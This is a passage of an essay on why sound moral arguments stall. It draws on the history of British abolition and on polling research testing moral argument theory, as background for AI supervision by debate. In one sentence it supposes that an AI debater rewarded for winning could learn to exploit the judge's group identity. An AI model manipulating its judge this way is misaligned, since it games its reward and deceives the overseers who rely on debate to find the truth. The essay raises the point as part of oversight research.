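Unlike a general appeal to compassion, this idea explains why people with little sympathy for Africans might sign a petition for their freedom. But the evidence for it is thin. Almost none of the original petitions survive, so historians cannot check how many signers were workers, let alone why they signed. Some workers opposed abolition. *The Breakthrough 1787–92* cites a 1792 letter from the mayor of Liverpool about ship carpenters who talked of pulling down abolitionists' houses if Parliament ended the trade. Their jobs depended on the trade, so their hostility doesn't show what workers elsewhere thought.

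Religion explains working-class support at least as well as concern for the dignity of labor does. In November and December 1830, Protestant congregations outside the Church of England sent Parliament about 2,200 of the 2,600 antislavery petitions it received. By one estimate, 95 percent of Wesleyan Methodists, many of them artisans, signed a petition in 1833. Jones thinks this figure is too high but accepts that support was very broad. A potter who signed in his chapel may have cared about the dignity of labor, but he had also just heard his minister call slavery a sin.

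### Brown on moral capital

Christopher Leslie Brown's history *Moral Capital* (2006) gives a more detailed account of how the campaign began. Brown argues that many educated Britons disliked slavery long before 1787 but did not think they could or should do anything about it. He therefore separates the question of why people came to disapprove of slavery from the question of why some of them organized against it.

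His answer to the second question begins with the American war. Defeat made the British argue about what kind of empire they had, and opposition to slavery became a way to show that the nation deserved its power. Moral capital is the credit a person or country earns by supporting an admirable cause and can then use for other purposes. Evangelicals like Wilberforce sincerely opposed the slave trade, but they also hoped leading a popular humanitarian campaign would win respect for serious religion and help them reform British morals.

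This is close to Appiah's idea of national honor, and it supports his view that disapproval alone was not enough to produce a movement. But moral capital depends on moral belief, since Britain could gain credit by abolishing the slave trade only if enough people thought the trade was wrong. Brown's account also relies much more on the plans of particular groups and the accident of a lost war than on a change in a shared code. He thinks that without that war, organized abolition might have come much later or taken a different form.

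### Davis's case against a single cause

Davis, a leading historian of slavery, accepts that honor mattered to abolition. But he objects that Appiah makes it the central cause by treating the moral arguments as a fixed background, when Davis thinks they were constantly changing.

He writes that for thousands of years people around the world accepted slavery with hardly any protest. Aristotle, Augustine and Aquinas regarded it as a necessary part of an imperfect world. John Locke, the philosopher of liberty, defended slavery in the Americas. Francis Hutcheson and Montesquieu attacked it in the eighteenth century, but antislavery arguments reached large numbers of people only near the century's end. Campaigners such as the American Quakers John Woolman and Anthony Benezet had to build an audience for these arguments, with help from allies on both sides of the Atlantic.

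Quakers and then Methodists came to see slavery as a sin they had a duty to fight, and a new culture of compassion made readers more sensitive to cruelty. Wilberforce believed God had presented slavery as a target for a crusade to revive Christianity in a materialistic nation. Davis calls the result "a virtual revolution in moral perception," meaning that people who had known about slavery all their lives began to see it differently.

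Reformers also knew how to organize by then. Charitable societies had recently founded hospitals, rescued abandoned children and campaigned for better prisons and asylums. Supporters of the radical politician John Wilkes had shown how to flood Parliament with petitions. Davis says that Appiah overlooks these precedents in explaining how passive disapproval turned into action.

In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, the philosopher Agnes Tam argues, with Appiah and against Elizabeth Anderson, that Britons understood slavery to be wrong long before the movement began. Her best evidence is that defenders of the trade in Parliament avoided questions of justice and talked about Britain's economic interests. But they were speaking after the campaign had started, and they may have avoided the moral question because abolitionists had made it unwinnable.

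Tam also writes that until the 1770s only a tiny part of the elite and clergy opposed slavery, while the public considered the slave trade a necessary evil. Someone who thinks a practice is a necessary evil has accepted one argument against it, but may never have heard a good argument that the country could do without it or that she shared responsibility for it. Davis is therefore more convincing about the public as a whole, even if Appiah and Tam are right that many people already felt uneasy.

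Davis admits that historians have no direct evidence of the main actors' real motives, which limits his own explanation as much as Appiah's. Chapels, for example, spread the belief that slavery was sinful, but they also provided meeting rooms, volunteers and a captive audience. Historians cannot tell from the petition counts whether the belief or the practical help mattered more.

### Did argument do any of the work?

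In *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002), the political scientist Neta Crawford argues that ethical arguments were an important cause of the end of slavery, forced labor and colonial rule, though never the only one. On her account, persuasive arguments make a normal practice seem first questionable and then illegitimate. If reformers get new laws passed, those laws become the starting point for the next argument.

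British abolition followed roughly this path. Dolben's Act left the trade legal, but in passing it Parliament conceded that it should limit the trade's cruelty. By 1792 most MPs were willing to say that the trade should end eventually, and they disputed when. After 1807, slaveholders had to explain why it was still legal to own a person in Jamaica when it was illegal to buy one in Africa. This sequence fits Crawford's theory, but it would also fit a theory in which power shifted slowly and speakers adapted their arguments to the shift.

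The sugar boycott provides better evidence, because one pamphlet can be traced to its readers. In 1791 William Fox published a pamphlet arguing that people who bought sugar were responsible for the slave trade. He calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could save one person from slavery or murder by giving it up for 21 months. Fox was applying the ancient principle that murder is wrong, but most readers had not seen it applied to buying sugar.

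William Dickson, who toured Scotland for the abolition society in early 1792, wrote of the pamphlet, "I have met with no man who has read it without conviction." In Edinburgh he met a clergyman and a lawyer who had opposed abolition but joined the local society after reading it. He thought the cause was gaining wherever the pamphlet had reached. In England, Clarkson noticed that more people gave up sugar as more copies circulated.

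Both men were judging their own campaign's propaganda, and the pamphlet may have sold best where people already sympathized. Their reports are still unusually direct evidence that an argument changed both opinions and behavior within months. They also weaken Appiah's claim that the moral arguments were not new. He is right that the basic principle was old, but the campaign added facts about the ships and a new claim about who was to blame.

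### How slavery differed from dueling

Appiah's premise is that people knew the arguments against a practice long before it ended. This is true of dueling, which church and law had condemned for two centuries, but it is true of British slavery only in a narrower sense. Most British people had not met a serious case for abolition before the 1780s. By the spring of 1792, hundreds of thousands had heard the arguments and signed petitions, yet the trade lasted another fifteen years and slavery another forty-one.

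Honor did little to cause that delay. A gentleman who refused a duel might lose the respect of his friends, but a Leeds shopkeeper could give up sugar and sign a petition against slavery without much risk to his reputation. He could not free anyone, however. The law protected slavery, owners had fortunes at stake, and Leeds had no MP until 1832. Persuading people like him was not enough, because their opponents had more votes in Parliament. Honor may have done more to preserve slavery in the American South, which Davis criticizes Appiah for ignoring.

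Ridicule had almost no role either. As Davis says, it is hard to imagine anyone ending slavery by making it look silly, whereas cartoonists laughed at Wellington and Kang Youwei feared that foreigners were laughing at China. Appiah's premise that the honor code changed before the practice ended is therefore only partly true here. National reputation helped to start the campaign and strengthened it after 1807, and the dignity of labor may have added signatures in the 1830s. But the changes in Parliament and the revolt in Jamaica explain the timing of the two Acts better than either of these.

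This history is more encouraging for supervision by debate than the history of dueling. A judge is more like the shopkeeper than the slave-owner, because he can reach a verdict without giving up a fortune or defeating anyone in Parliament. Many people in the shopkeeper's position seem to have responded to the arguments once they heard them. The owners did not, and Jamaica's assembly responded to emancipation by passing harsh vagrancy laws, while planters there went on having their apprentices flogged.

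## Philosophical explanations of why sound moral arguments stall

Peter Singer, an Australian utilitarian philosopher, gives reasoning a much larger part in moral progress than Appiah does. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he starts from the ordinary need to justify oneself to others. Suppose a villager takes more than his share of water from the well. He can't defend himself by saying that he likes water, because everyone does. He has to give a reason the other villagers could accept, such as having a sick child, and the same reason will entitle them to extra water when their own children are sick. Someone can then ask why it doesn't also cover a sick child in the next village. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it can take people further than they meant to go.

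According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Progress*, Singer believes that reasoning leads to the objective truth that everybody's interests deserve equal consideration. He credits reasoning with much of the move away from feudalism, racism and sexism. Long delays are consistent with his view, since selfishness, custom and loyalty to one's own group all work against reasoning.

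His view also helps explain why so many reforms went in the same direction. Honor alone doesn't explain this, because honor codes have both supported and opposed dueling. The philosopher Michael Huemer points to the decline of slavery, torture and colonialism over recent centuries, and argues that the best explanation is that liberal values are true. But some of this agreement came from force. After 1815, as the historian Alec Ryrie recounts in *How We Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (2015), Britain pressured other European powers into banning the slave trade and used its navy to suppress it.

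Thomas Nagel, who also believes in objective moral truth, thinks some arguments stall because people don't yet have the concepts to understand them. Someone living under feudalism could not have reasoned his way to freedom of religion, because he had no modern idea of individual autonomy or of what makes a government legitimate. But Nagel thinks anyone who could take another person's objections seriously could have seen that slavery was wrong.

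*Slavery's absence from histories of moral and political philosophy* (2024) reports that university courses in moral philosophy regularly covered slavery from the sixteenth century until abolition. Professional philosophers therefore had time to see that it was wrong, but the paper reports that the leading textbooks were deeply conservative about it even for their time. If these philosophers simply reasoned badly, Singer needs to explain why so many of them made mistakes that suited slave owners.

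### Anderson on unaccountable power

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, blames power when sound moral arguments stall. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes moral principles as ones that "we can will together." This makes morality partly empirical, because a philosopher thinking alone doesn't know what other people can accept.

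Anderson doubts that thought experiments can supply this knowledge. In an article on abortion, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that people grow from seeds that drift through the window and take root in the carpet. Anderson replies that a society where people reproduced like this would be so different from ours that we have no idea which moral rules would suit it. People often regret carefully considered real decisions, and she expects imaginary ones to be even less reliable.

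Power makes moral reasoning worse. People who don't have to answer to those they control can usually enforce what they want, and Anderson thinks they will struggle to distinguish it from what is right. They may accept a sound principle and still distort the facts so that it doesn't apply.

Her main example is the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who believed in universal rights and opposed slavery, but wanted to end it over several decades. As Tam summarizes Anderson's account, Condorcet imagined that slaves freed all at once would form mobs, take revenge and bring down the plantation economy. He also imagined that their former masters, despite having raped and murdered slaves, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Yet he wanted women to have the vote and equal rights immediately, because he thought any delay would violate their rights. Anderson concludes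 that he was biased.

The comparison is useful because Condorcet applied the same principle to two groups. But he feared violence only from the slaves, so he could have treated the groups differently without caring less about slaves. Anderson would say that this fear was itself biased, since Condorcet was privileged and had no contact with the people he feared. That is plausible, but it makes his mistake look more like ignorance than self-interest.

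A common antislavery argument might also have misled him. Jorati (2025), in *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments*, discusses writers who attacked the racist claim that Black people were naturally inferior. One answer was that slavery had damaged the people it held. But this argument could also be used to support delaying emancipation because, as Ryrie points out, freeing people at once seemed irresponsible if slavery had made them unfit for freedom.

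### Contention and what it can prove

Anderson's remedy is contention, which means challenging a rule by disrupting its ordinary operation as well as by arguing. Slaves broke tools, left plantations without a pass and killed their owners' pigs to eat. Tam reports that the authorities in the French Caribbean and the American South responded to unrest by granting some rights, such as Saturday afternoons off and a formal way to complain about abuse.

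Anderson thinks contention makes powerful people listen and also gives them evidence. American slave owners claimed that their slaves were better off than factory workers in the North. But slaves kept escaping north, and free workers did not move south to become slaves. This was strong evidence against the owners' claim, and people could understand it without agreeing on a moral theory.

People with power can still explain such evidence away. According to Ryrie, Southerners admitted that slavery needed reform but said abolitionists were preventing it by stirring up discontent. Authorities who give in to unrest may have learned only that unrest harms them. It would be a better sign of learning if they kept the new rights in place after the pressure stopped.

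Anderson's account of the American civil rights movement is similarly ambiguous. She says that when television showed the violence of segregation, people in the North felt embarrassed and businesses there pressed their southern branches to desegregate because they were "starting to look bad." The protests revealed how violent the system was, but the businesses were protecting their reputations, which is closer to Appiah's explanation than to moral learning.

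Anderson also writes, in a passage Tam quotes, that the oppressed "must actively participate in that contention." This is too strong as a general condition for moral progress. Animals and small children can't organize a movement, yet many countries have passed laws to protect them. Her point is more convincing for people who can speak for themselves but have been ignored.

### Free labor as an experiment in living

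Following the American pragmatist John Dewey, Anderson thinks people should test moral principles by living under them. The end of slavery was such a test, because employers and former slaves had to find out how plantation societies would work with free labor.

The results of emancipation disappointed many white abolitionists. Production fell, and freed people refused to work the long hours they had worked as slaves. White observers took this as a sign that freed people were not ready for freedom. Anderson's better explanation is that they were growing food for themselves instead of sugar, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. White republicans admired men who were their own bosses but called Black farmers lazy when they tried to do the same.

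Planters also shaped the conditions of the experiment. UCLA Anderson Review, a business school publication unconnected to the philosopher, summarizes research on fourteen British Caribbean colonies. Their laws harshly punished workers who missed work or broke a contract, and some import taxes put small farmers' crops at a disadvantage. The researchers estimated that at least two-thirds of incarcerations resulted from this legal coercion. Low output under such laws is weak evidence of how free people would have worked without them.

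Even a fair trial would have needed an agreed measure of success. A planter could judge emancipation a failure by sugar output while a former slave judged it a success by the time she had with her children. The experiment could not settle which measure to use, so they still had to argue about it. Anderson proposes that everyone affected should help design and interpret the experiment. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she writes that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States fought over the terms of work and won more freedom than the theories of many white abolitionists would have given them. She claims only that this partly corrected racist views.

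### Can the process show that a change is progress?

Almost everyone now agrees that abolition was progress, but Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, wants a way to show this without assuming that our present views are right. She proposes examining how the change came about. If people changed their norms by reducing bias or by trying out new arrangements, we have some reason to trust the result. She compares this with a drug trial in which neither doctors nor patients know who received the real drug. Blinding makes the trial's answer more reliable, though not certain, and researchers can see this without knowing whether the drug works.

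Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, raises a difficulty for theories of this kind by criticizing the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who defines progress as a process of learning from experience. He objects that we can't tell learning from its opposite without an independent standard of what is true or right. For example, opponents of immigration in Germany and the United States think they have learned from experience that mass immigration fails. Fuerstein thinks they are badly wrong, but he would explain why by pointing to their moral and factual errors, not to how they reached their views.

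Anderson's drug trial comparison answers part of this objection, because some biases can be identified before anyone knows the right conclusion. Her test is harder to apply to social movements. She accepts that movements are not inherently progressive, and in *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014) she suggests asking whether a movement is "speaking truth to power." But people disagree about who has the power. By the 1850s, slave owners in the American South believed that fanatics were besieging their way of life. To reject their claim to be victims, we have to say that their slaves' interests counted too, which is already a moral judgment. But that judgment is modest and much easier to defend than a complete theory of justice.

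### Tam and the pull of the group

Tam accepts that power biases people, but thinks Anderson has misdescribed the British movement. Most of its members were white Britons talking to other white Britons. The former slaves Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano campaigned with the Sons of Africa, but they were a small minority, and slaves in the colonies could not take part directly. Tam thinks the public already knew that the slave trade was wrong, so she instead attributes their failure to act to loyalty to a shared idea of British honor.

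Tam explains this loyalty with the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of joint commitment. A group is jointly committed to a principle when each member has shown readiness to be bound by it together with the others, and all of them know this. Gilbert requires every member to have shown this readiness, while Tam thinks it is sufficient if enough members have. Going along with a practice can show it, without an explicit promise. The members then form a "we" and owe it to one another to comply. "We"-reasoning is reasoning from these commitments, or in Tam's words, "from us to us about us."

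For example, a mourner who wears red to a funeral where everyone expects black does nothing cruel or unjust, but the other mourners feel entitled to object. The obligation to wear black depends on what the group expects, so it would disappear if everyone stopped expecting it. Such obligations also hold only between members of the group, which is why Chinese families who bound their daughters' feet did not expect foreigners to do the same.

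This differs from the convention account, in which a family binds its daughter's feet because it would be worse off if it stopped alone. Tam thinks people also conform when they have nothing to lose. She imagines someone alone with an empty plastic bottle and no recycling bin in sight, who still feels ashamed to throw the bottle in the trash. The example isn't decisive, because that person may simply care about waste.

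Tam's examples from the segregated American South have the same problem. Citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, she says many restaurants and hotels turned Black customers away even though they would have made more money by serving everyone. Some later lobbied for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which made them stop. She thinks the owners felt bound by what other white people expected of them. But an owner who feared losing his white customers would have behaved the same way, and would also have welcomed a law that applied to his competitors.

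### How abolitionists reinterpreted British honor

Tam argues that before the 1770s the British took pride in their trade, prosperity and security of private property, all of which the slave trade served. A moral objection to the slave trade therefore conflicted with an idea of what it meant to be British. Abolitionists succeeded by showing that the British had misunderstood this idea.

Both sides of the slave trade debate agreed that Britain stood for freedom, but defenders of the trade meant the freedom to buy and sell property, while abolitionists meant freedom from another person's arbitrary power. The public took the ruling in Somerset's case to mean that slavery was a colonial corruption of English law, which supported the abolitionists' interpretation. Abolitionists called the planters "colonials," as if they were foreigners, and Quaker abolitionists played down their religion so that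 they could speak as Britons. The petitions then showed people how many others expected the country to act.

This explains how a widely shared opinion could suddenly become a movement. But most of Tam's evidence is what abolitionists wrote. Their poems and pamphlets show which reasons they expected to work, but not which ones persuaded the people who signed. Her conclusion that most Britons joined for patriotic reasons goes further than this evidence allows.

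The phrase "national sin" illustrates the problem. Tam takes it to mean that slavery disgraced the mother country, but Ryrie thinks it was a warning that God would punish the whole nation. Many Britons wondered which sin had lost them the American war, and in 1783 they learned that the crew of a slave ship, the *Zong*, had drowned 131 captives for the insurance money. Someone who feared God's punishment was reasoning as a member of a nation but may not have cared about its honor.

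### Did the British already know?

Anderson and Tam disagree about how many people thought slavery was wrong three hundred years ago, which historians can partly check. Anderson says very few did, and Ryrie's and Davis's histories support her. Ryrie also shows how eccentric outright opponents of slavery could look. In the 1730s the Quaker Benjamin Lay walked into a meeting dressed as a soldier and stabbed a Bible in which he had hidden a bladder of red juice. In 1742 Jacobus Capitein, an African-born minister who had been enslaved as a child, published a defense of slavery that went through five editions in a year.

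Evidence that Tam herself cites also counts against her explanation. To show that the whole nation accepted the slave trade, she quotes the Scottish writer Robert Bisset, who claimed in 1805 that "no opponent of arbitrary power ever questioned the justice of Negro slavery." Bisset was exaggerating, but if he was even roughly right, the public did not secretly know that slavery was unjust.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate slavery from the slave trade. Ryrie says the trade was almost impossible to defend on Christian grounds, because the Bible condemns "man-stealing," and that hardly anyone tried. Slavery itself was much easier to defend. Tam is therefore probably right that many Britons were uneasy about the trade before 1787, but she has not shown that they already rejected slavery. Abolitionists still had to convince people that slavery itself was wrong.

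Tam's other objection, that slaves were not equal participants, is stronger for 1807 than for 1833. The Jamaican revolt of 1831 began as a general strike led by Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon. Sharpe told a missionary he had learned from the Bible that whites had no more right to enslave Black people than Black people had to enslave whites. The revolt was contention in Anderson's sense, and it helped bring about emancipation.

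But attacks on white missionaries upset the British public more than Sharpe's argument did. Ryrie describes how the stained neckerchief of a missionary whom a mob had tarred and feathered went on show around the country. Eight years earlier, one missionary's death in a Demerara prison had caused more outrage in Britain than the killing of 250 slaves. Slaves forced Britons to confront slavery, as Anderson's theory predicts, but Britons responded most strongly when the victims were people like themselves, as Tam's predicts.

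### Are "We"-reasons a kind of argument?

Tam presents "We"-reasoning as something that moral reasoning lacks. Yet she also describes it as an exchange of reasons and evidence, so it is better understood as a kind of argument. Compare two arguments that an abolitionist might have made:

- Nobody should hold arbitrary power over another person. Slave owners hold such power. So slavery is wrong.
- We British reject arbitrary power. Slave owners hold such power. So we British can't support slavery.

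Both arguments rely on the same factual claim about slave owners, and someone could challenge either by disputing it. Their first premises differ, so the first argument is meant for everyone, while the second can persuade only people who think of themselves as British and accept its account of what that means.

A "We"-reason can therefore make a bad moral argument persuasive as well as a sound one. Defenders of the trade also appealed to British freedom. Tam concedes that if no one in a group recognizes a wrong, "We"-reasoning will not correct them, and outsiders may then have to argue with them on moral grounds. An AI debater rewarded for winning could learn to appeal to the judge's group identity, whichever side it was arguing.

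Anderson has moved some way toward Tam's view. In *Can We Talk?*, she argues that when people hear a moral concern as an attack on their group's standing, they avoid considering the facts so that they won't have to feel shame or blame. This also complicates Appiah's advice to reformers, because shaming a group may make it change its honor code or may make its members stop listening.

American debates over slavery show another way a sound argument can fail. White Southerners pointed out that the Bible regulates slavery and never condemns it outright. Ryrie judges that "in debating terms" they had the upper hand. Their opponents had to appeal to the general spirit of the Bible, and a few eventually decided that the Bible was not the final authority on slavery. An honest, impartial judge might have ruled for the Southerners, because both sides had started from the premise that it was.

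Ryrie says Black Protestants found these arguments easier to answer because they talked about the evils of slavery instead of disputing texts. The white abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison said he had never hated slavery so intensely as when he heard Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from it. As Anderson would expect, Douglass gave Garrison evidence that no debate about scripture could have given him.

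### Moody-Adams on what a movement has to prove

In *Making Space for Justice* (2022), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams gives social movements a larger intellectual role than Tam does. She calls their work "engaged moral inquiry" and thinks they discover truths about justice that philosophers have missed. One is that justice requires both respect and compassion, a combination she calls humane regard. The history of abolition partly supports her view. Many white abolitionists stressed the cruelty of slavery and felt that they should pity and protect slaves. Black abolitionists corrected them by demanding equal political and legal rights.

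Moody-Adams also divides persuasion into three steps, which makes it easier to see where an argument has stalled. A movement must convince people that something is unjust and needs to be addressed, then that there is a reasonable remedy they can hope for, and finally that the remedy is possible in practice. Condorcet was convinced of the first point but not the last, as were Britons who called the slave trade a necessary evil. Repeating that slavery was cruel would not have answered their doubts about whether a remedy was possible in practice.

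Like Anderson, Moody-Adams has to explain why some movements make people's views worse. She says that regressive movements are often a backlash against progressive ones and that panic and fear often drive them. This describes many cases, but we can't use fear to tell regressive movements from progressive ones, because British abolitionists also frightened people with warnings of slave revolts and God's anger.

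In a more recent paper, *Social Movements as Agents of Change?* (forthcoming, according to her 2025 publication list), Tam argues that movements depend on stories about who "we" are. Melodrama is especially good at uniting people who feel oppressed, but it is also likely to mislead them about what caused their troubles and whom to blame. Her example is the white supremacy movement in the United States.

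## Opinion surveys that test whether arguments predict moral change

The evidence on recent moral changes is better than the evidence on the petitions of 1792, because pollsters have asked large samples the same moral questions for about fifty years, while nobody can ask the petitioners which argument persuaded them. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, point out that American liberals and conservatives have both moved in a liberal direction on most moral issues. Opinion shifted too quickly for generational differences to explain, so many individuals must have changed their minds.

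Michael Huemer would explain this shared direction by saying that liberal values are true, while moral argument theory explains it without taking a position on whether they are. *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2015) proposed the theory's basic idea that an argument succeeds if it fits its audience's values, and that some kinds of argument fit nearly everyone's. This research is the strongest quantitative case that arguments drive moral change, though most of the tests come from the small group of researchers who developed the theory.

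### Assumptions and equations

The theory borrows its categories from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral arguments by the concern they appeal to. Individualizing arguments appeal to harm, fairness or liberty ("we should not be cruel"). Binding arguments appeal to loyalty, authority or purity ("we should conform to the traditions of society"). The theory then makes three assumptions:

- People sometimes hear arguments for opinions they don't hold, and occasionally change their minds.
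- Individualizing arguments carry weight with nearly everyone, while binding arguments carry weight only with moral conservatives.
- Only certain arguments can credibly support a given side. People usually defend gay marriage by appealing to fairness and liberty, and oppose it by appealing to purity and authority.

The side of an issue that individualizing arguments support better has the argument advantage. Liberals are more likely to switch to that side than away from it. Conservatives find both sides equally persuasive, so they drift toward whichever opinion they hear defended more often. As liberals switch, that is increasingly the opinion with the argument advantage.

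*Global directions of change in moral norms* gives the model as two equations. Let l be the share of liberals who hold the advantaged opinion at time t, and c the share of conservatives who do. Over one time step, these shares change as follows:

l(t+1) − l(t) = ds[a(1 − l)(ql + (1 − q)c) − (1 − a)(1 − q)(l − c)]

c(t+1) − c(t) = dsq(l − c)

The other symbols are:

- d, the probability that a person hears an argument for someone else's opinion during the step.
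- s, the probability that an argument persuades a listener who disagrees with it, if it carries full weight with that listener.
- a, the size of the argument advantage, between 0 and 1. A liberal who hears an argument against the advantaged opinion switches with probability (1 − a)s instead of s.
- q, the share of liberals in the population.

Suppose half of each group holds the advantaged opinion, a is 0.4, and d times s is 0.1. A quarter of liberals reject the opinion and come across someone who holds it, and a tenth of them switch, which adds 2.5 percentage points to support among liberals. Another quarter hold it and come across someone who rejects it, but only 6 percent of them switch, which subtracts 1.5 points. Support therefore rises from 50 to 51 percent. Conservatives switch equally often in both directions, so their support stays at 50 percent.

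In the next step, conservative support begins to rise because support is now higher among liberals. If half the population is liberal, conservative support rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01, or a twentieth of a percentage point. It keeps rising as long as liberal support is higher.

Averaging the two equations over the whole population shows that overall support, m, rises by dsqa × l(1 − m) in each step. Opinion therefore moves faster when people hear more arguments, when more of them are liberals, and when the argument advantage is larger. The formula gives zero if nobody holds the opinion yet, so change can't start without a few dissenters, and the model doesn't explain where they come from.

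### Polling in the United States and in 94 societies

In 2019 Strimling and three colleagues tested the theory against 44 years of American polling on 74 moral issues. According to Jansson and Strimling, the balance of individualizing arguments explained more than half of the variation across issues in how fast opinion changed, while binding arguments explained little. Strimling told Stockholm University that this was why support for gay and lesbian rights grew so quickly, because the arguments for same-sex marriage appeal to fairness and those against it appeal to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia and banning pornography moved more slowly because both sides have strong arguments.

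*Global directions of change in moral norms* extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies, using two international survey programs that began in the 1980s. To measure argument advantage, the researchers recruited 965 people online in the United States and Greece. Each participant gave an opinion on an issue, then rated from 0 to 1 how well a list of general arguments could support that opinion and the opposite one. An opinion's argument advantage is its average rating for harm, fairness and liberty arguments minus the opposite opinion's average.

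Suppose a participant rates the harm, fairness and liberty arguments for accepting divorce at 0.5, 1 and 1, and those against it at 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The averages are 0.83 and 0.17, so this participant gives accepting divorce an advantage of 0.67. The researchers averaged these advantage scores over at least 200 people per issue. Greeks and Americans gave nearly identical scores, as did men and women.

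The researchers had committed in advance to testing the theory on two sets of issues. Across ten issues in 50 societies, argument advantage correlated with the change in opinion at 0.87. Across fifteen issues in 14 societies, the correlation was 0.54, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.83, so the true relationship there could be very weak. Across all 33 issues, using all the available data, the correlation was 0.63, which means argument advantage accounts for about 40 percent of the variation between issues.

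The same calculation for binding arguments gave a correlation of −0.65, so opinions with better binding support tended to lose ground. This seems surprising because binding arguments in the model persuade conservatives and have no effect on liberals, so they shouldn't reduce support for an opinion. The likely reason is that opinions supported by appeals to fairness and liberty often face opponents who appeal to purity and authority. This overlap makes the result harder to interpret. If religion and deference to authority weakened for other reasons, binding arguments would have become less persuasive, and opinions backed by fairness and liberty would have gained ground even if individualizing arguments had persuaded nobody new.

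### Immigrant rights and other failed predictions

The prediction failed most clearly on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Support fell, even though only the two questions about homosexuality had a larger argument advantage. The table gives some of the study's results from all available data. The odds are the share of people who agree divided by the share who disagree, and agreement grew if the odds were multiplied by more than 1. Multiplying the odds by 1.9 over ten years would raise support from 50 percent to about 66 percent.

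| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in odds over ten years (multiplied by) |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 1.90 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 1.43 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | 1.70 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Parents beating their children can be justified | −0.28 | 1.15 |
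| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | 0.68 |

The researchers suggest that opinion on immigrant rights changed because the facts changed. The number of migrants grew, and people may have worried about economic and social consequences that the list of moral arguments doesn't cover. This is plausible, but facts changed on other issues too, and the theory provides no way to predict when such changes will outweigh the arguments.

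Another possible explanation, which the survey can't test, is that the question is about who belongs to the group. Agnes Tam's "We"-reasoning would then be especially strong, because someone who asks what citizens owe one another has already left immigrants out.

The theory also mispredicted changes in opinion on issues other than immigrant rights. Acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly although the arguments against it had the advantage, and acceptance of soft drugs grew far faster than its modest advantage would suggest. We should expect a few errors because these are averages over different groups of countries, some with only two surveys. The theory accounts for 40 percent of the variation, so it can be useful and still be wrong about any particular issue.

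### Did the arguments cause the change?

Participants rated the arguments after most of the change had happened, so their ratings may reflect hindsight. Someone who has watched same-sex marriage become law in one country after another may find it obvious that fairness supports it, but in 1975 the same person might not have thought fairness had anything to do with marriage. People who agree with an opinion give it nearly the same score as people who disagree, so they are not just favoring their own side, but both sides could share the same hindsight. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time.

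A forecast avoids this problem. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) predicted American opinion on 102 questions before the General Social Survey, a large national poll, released its next round of data. Their test was whether the theory would beat a forecast of no change. The survey, delayed by the pandemic until 2021, repeated 60 of the questions. The theory passed narrowly, with a typical error of about 5.4 percentage points compared with 5.7 for the no-change forecast. It predicted the direction of change correctly for 68 percent of the questions and explained 13 percent of the variation in how much opinion changed. Extending past trends gave equally accurate forecasts.

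The forecasters were unlucky in their timing, because the survey moved from interviews to an online questionnaire and its response rate fell from 60 to 17 percent. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol also seem to have shifted opinion on policing, racism and free speech. Leaving out fourteen questions connected with these events raises the explained variation to 39 percent, and the theory then predicts better than past trends do, but Strimling and colleagues had not planned this exclusion in advance.

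Rising education and incomes don't fully explain the trends in opinion. In *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2023) studied 35 American policy questions, such as whether libraries should remove books about homosexuality. Support for removing them fell from 40 percent in 1974 to 14 percent in 2018. After controlling for each person's education, income, news reading, age, sex and race, the researchers still found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and the trend in opinion.

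These controls compare people with similar schooling and incomes in different years, so they can't rule out an effect of prosperity on the whole society, including people who did not get richer themselves. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that as countries become prosperous, people care less about economic security and more about self-expression and individual rights. *Global directions of change in moral norms* argues in response that no such theory has predicted which issues will change fastest.

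But Inglehart's idea can also predict the same correlation. If people in richer societies give more weight to harm, fairness and liberty, the opinions that these concerns support best should gain the most, even if nobody persuaded anyone. Argument advantage measures how well an opinion fits certain values, so it can't show on its own whether people heard arguments or changed their values. Eriksson and colleagues accept that other causal interpretations are possible, and suggest that rising prosperity after industrialization may have started the process.

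Evidence about political discussion helps a little in testing the theories, because only moral argument theory gives conversation a central role. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) used two American surveys, one covering 27 issues and 17,653 people and the other 81 issues and 4,395 people. Liberals who discussed politics more often were more likely to hold the advantaged opinion, and the difference was larger on issues with a larger advantage. Among conservatives, discussion made little difference. The result for conservatives counts against the idea that talking about politics just makes people repeat their own side's views, since talkative conservatives would then have been more conservative. But liberals who enjoy politics may differ from other liberals in ways that affect both how much they talk about it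 and what they think.

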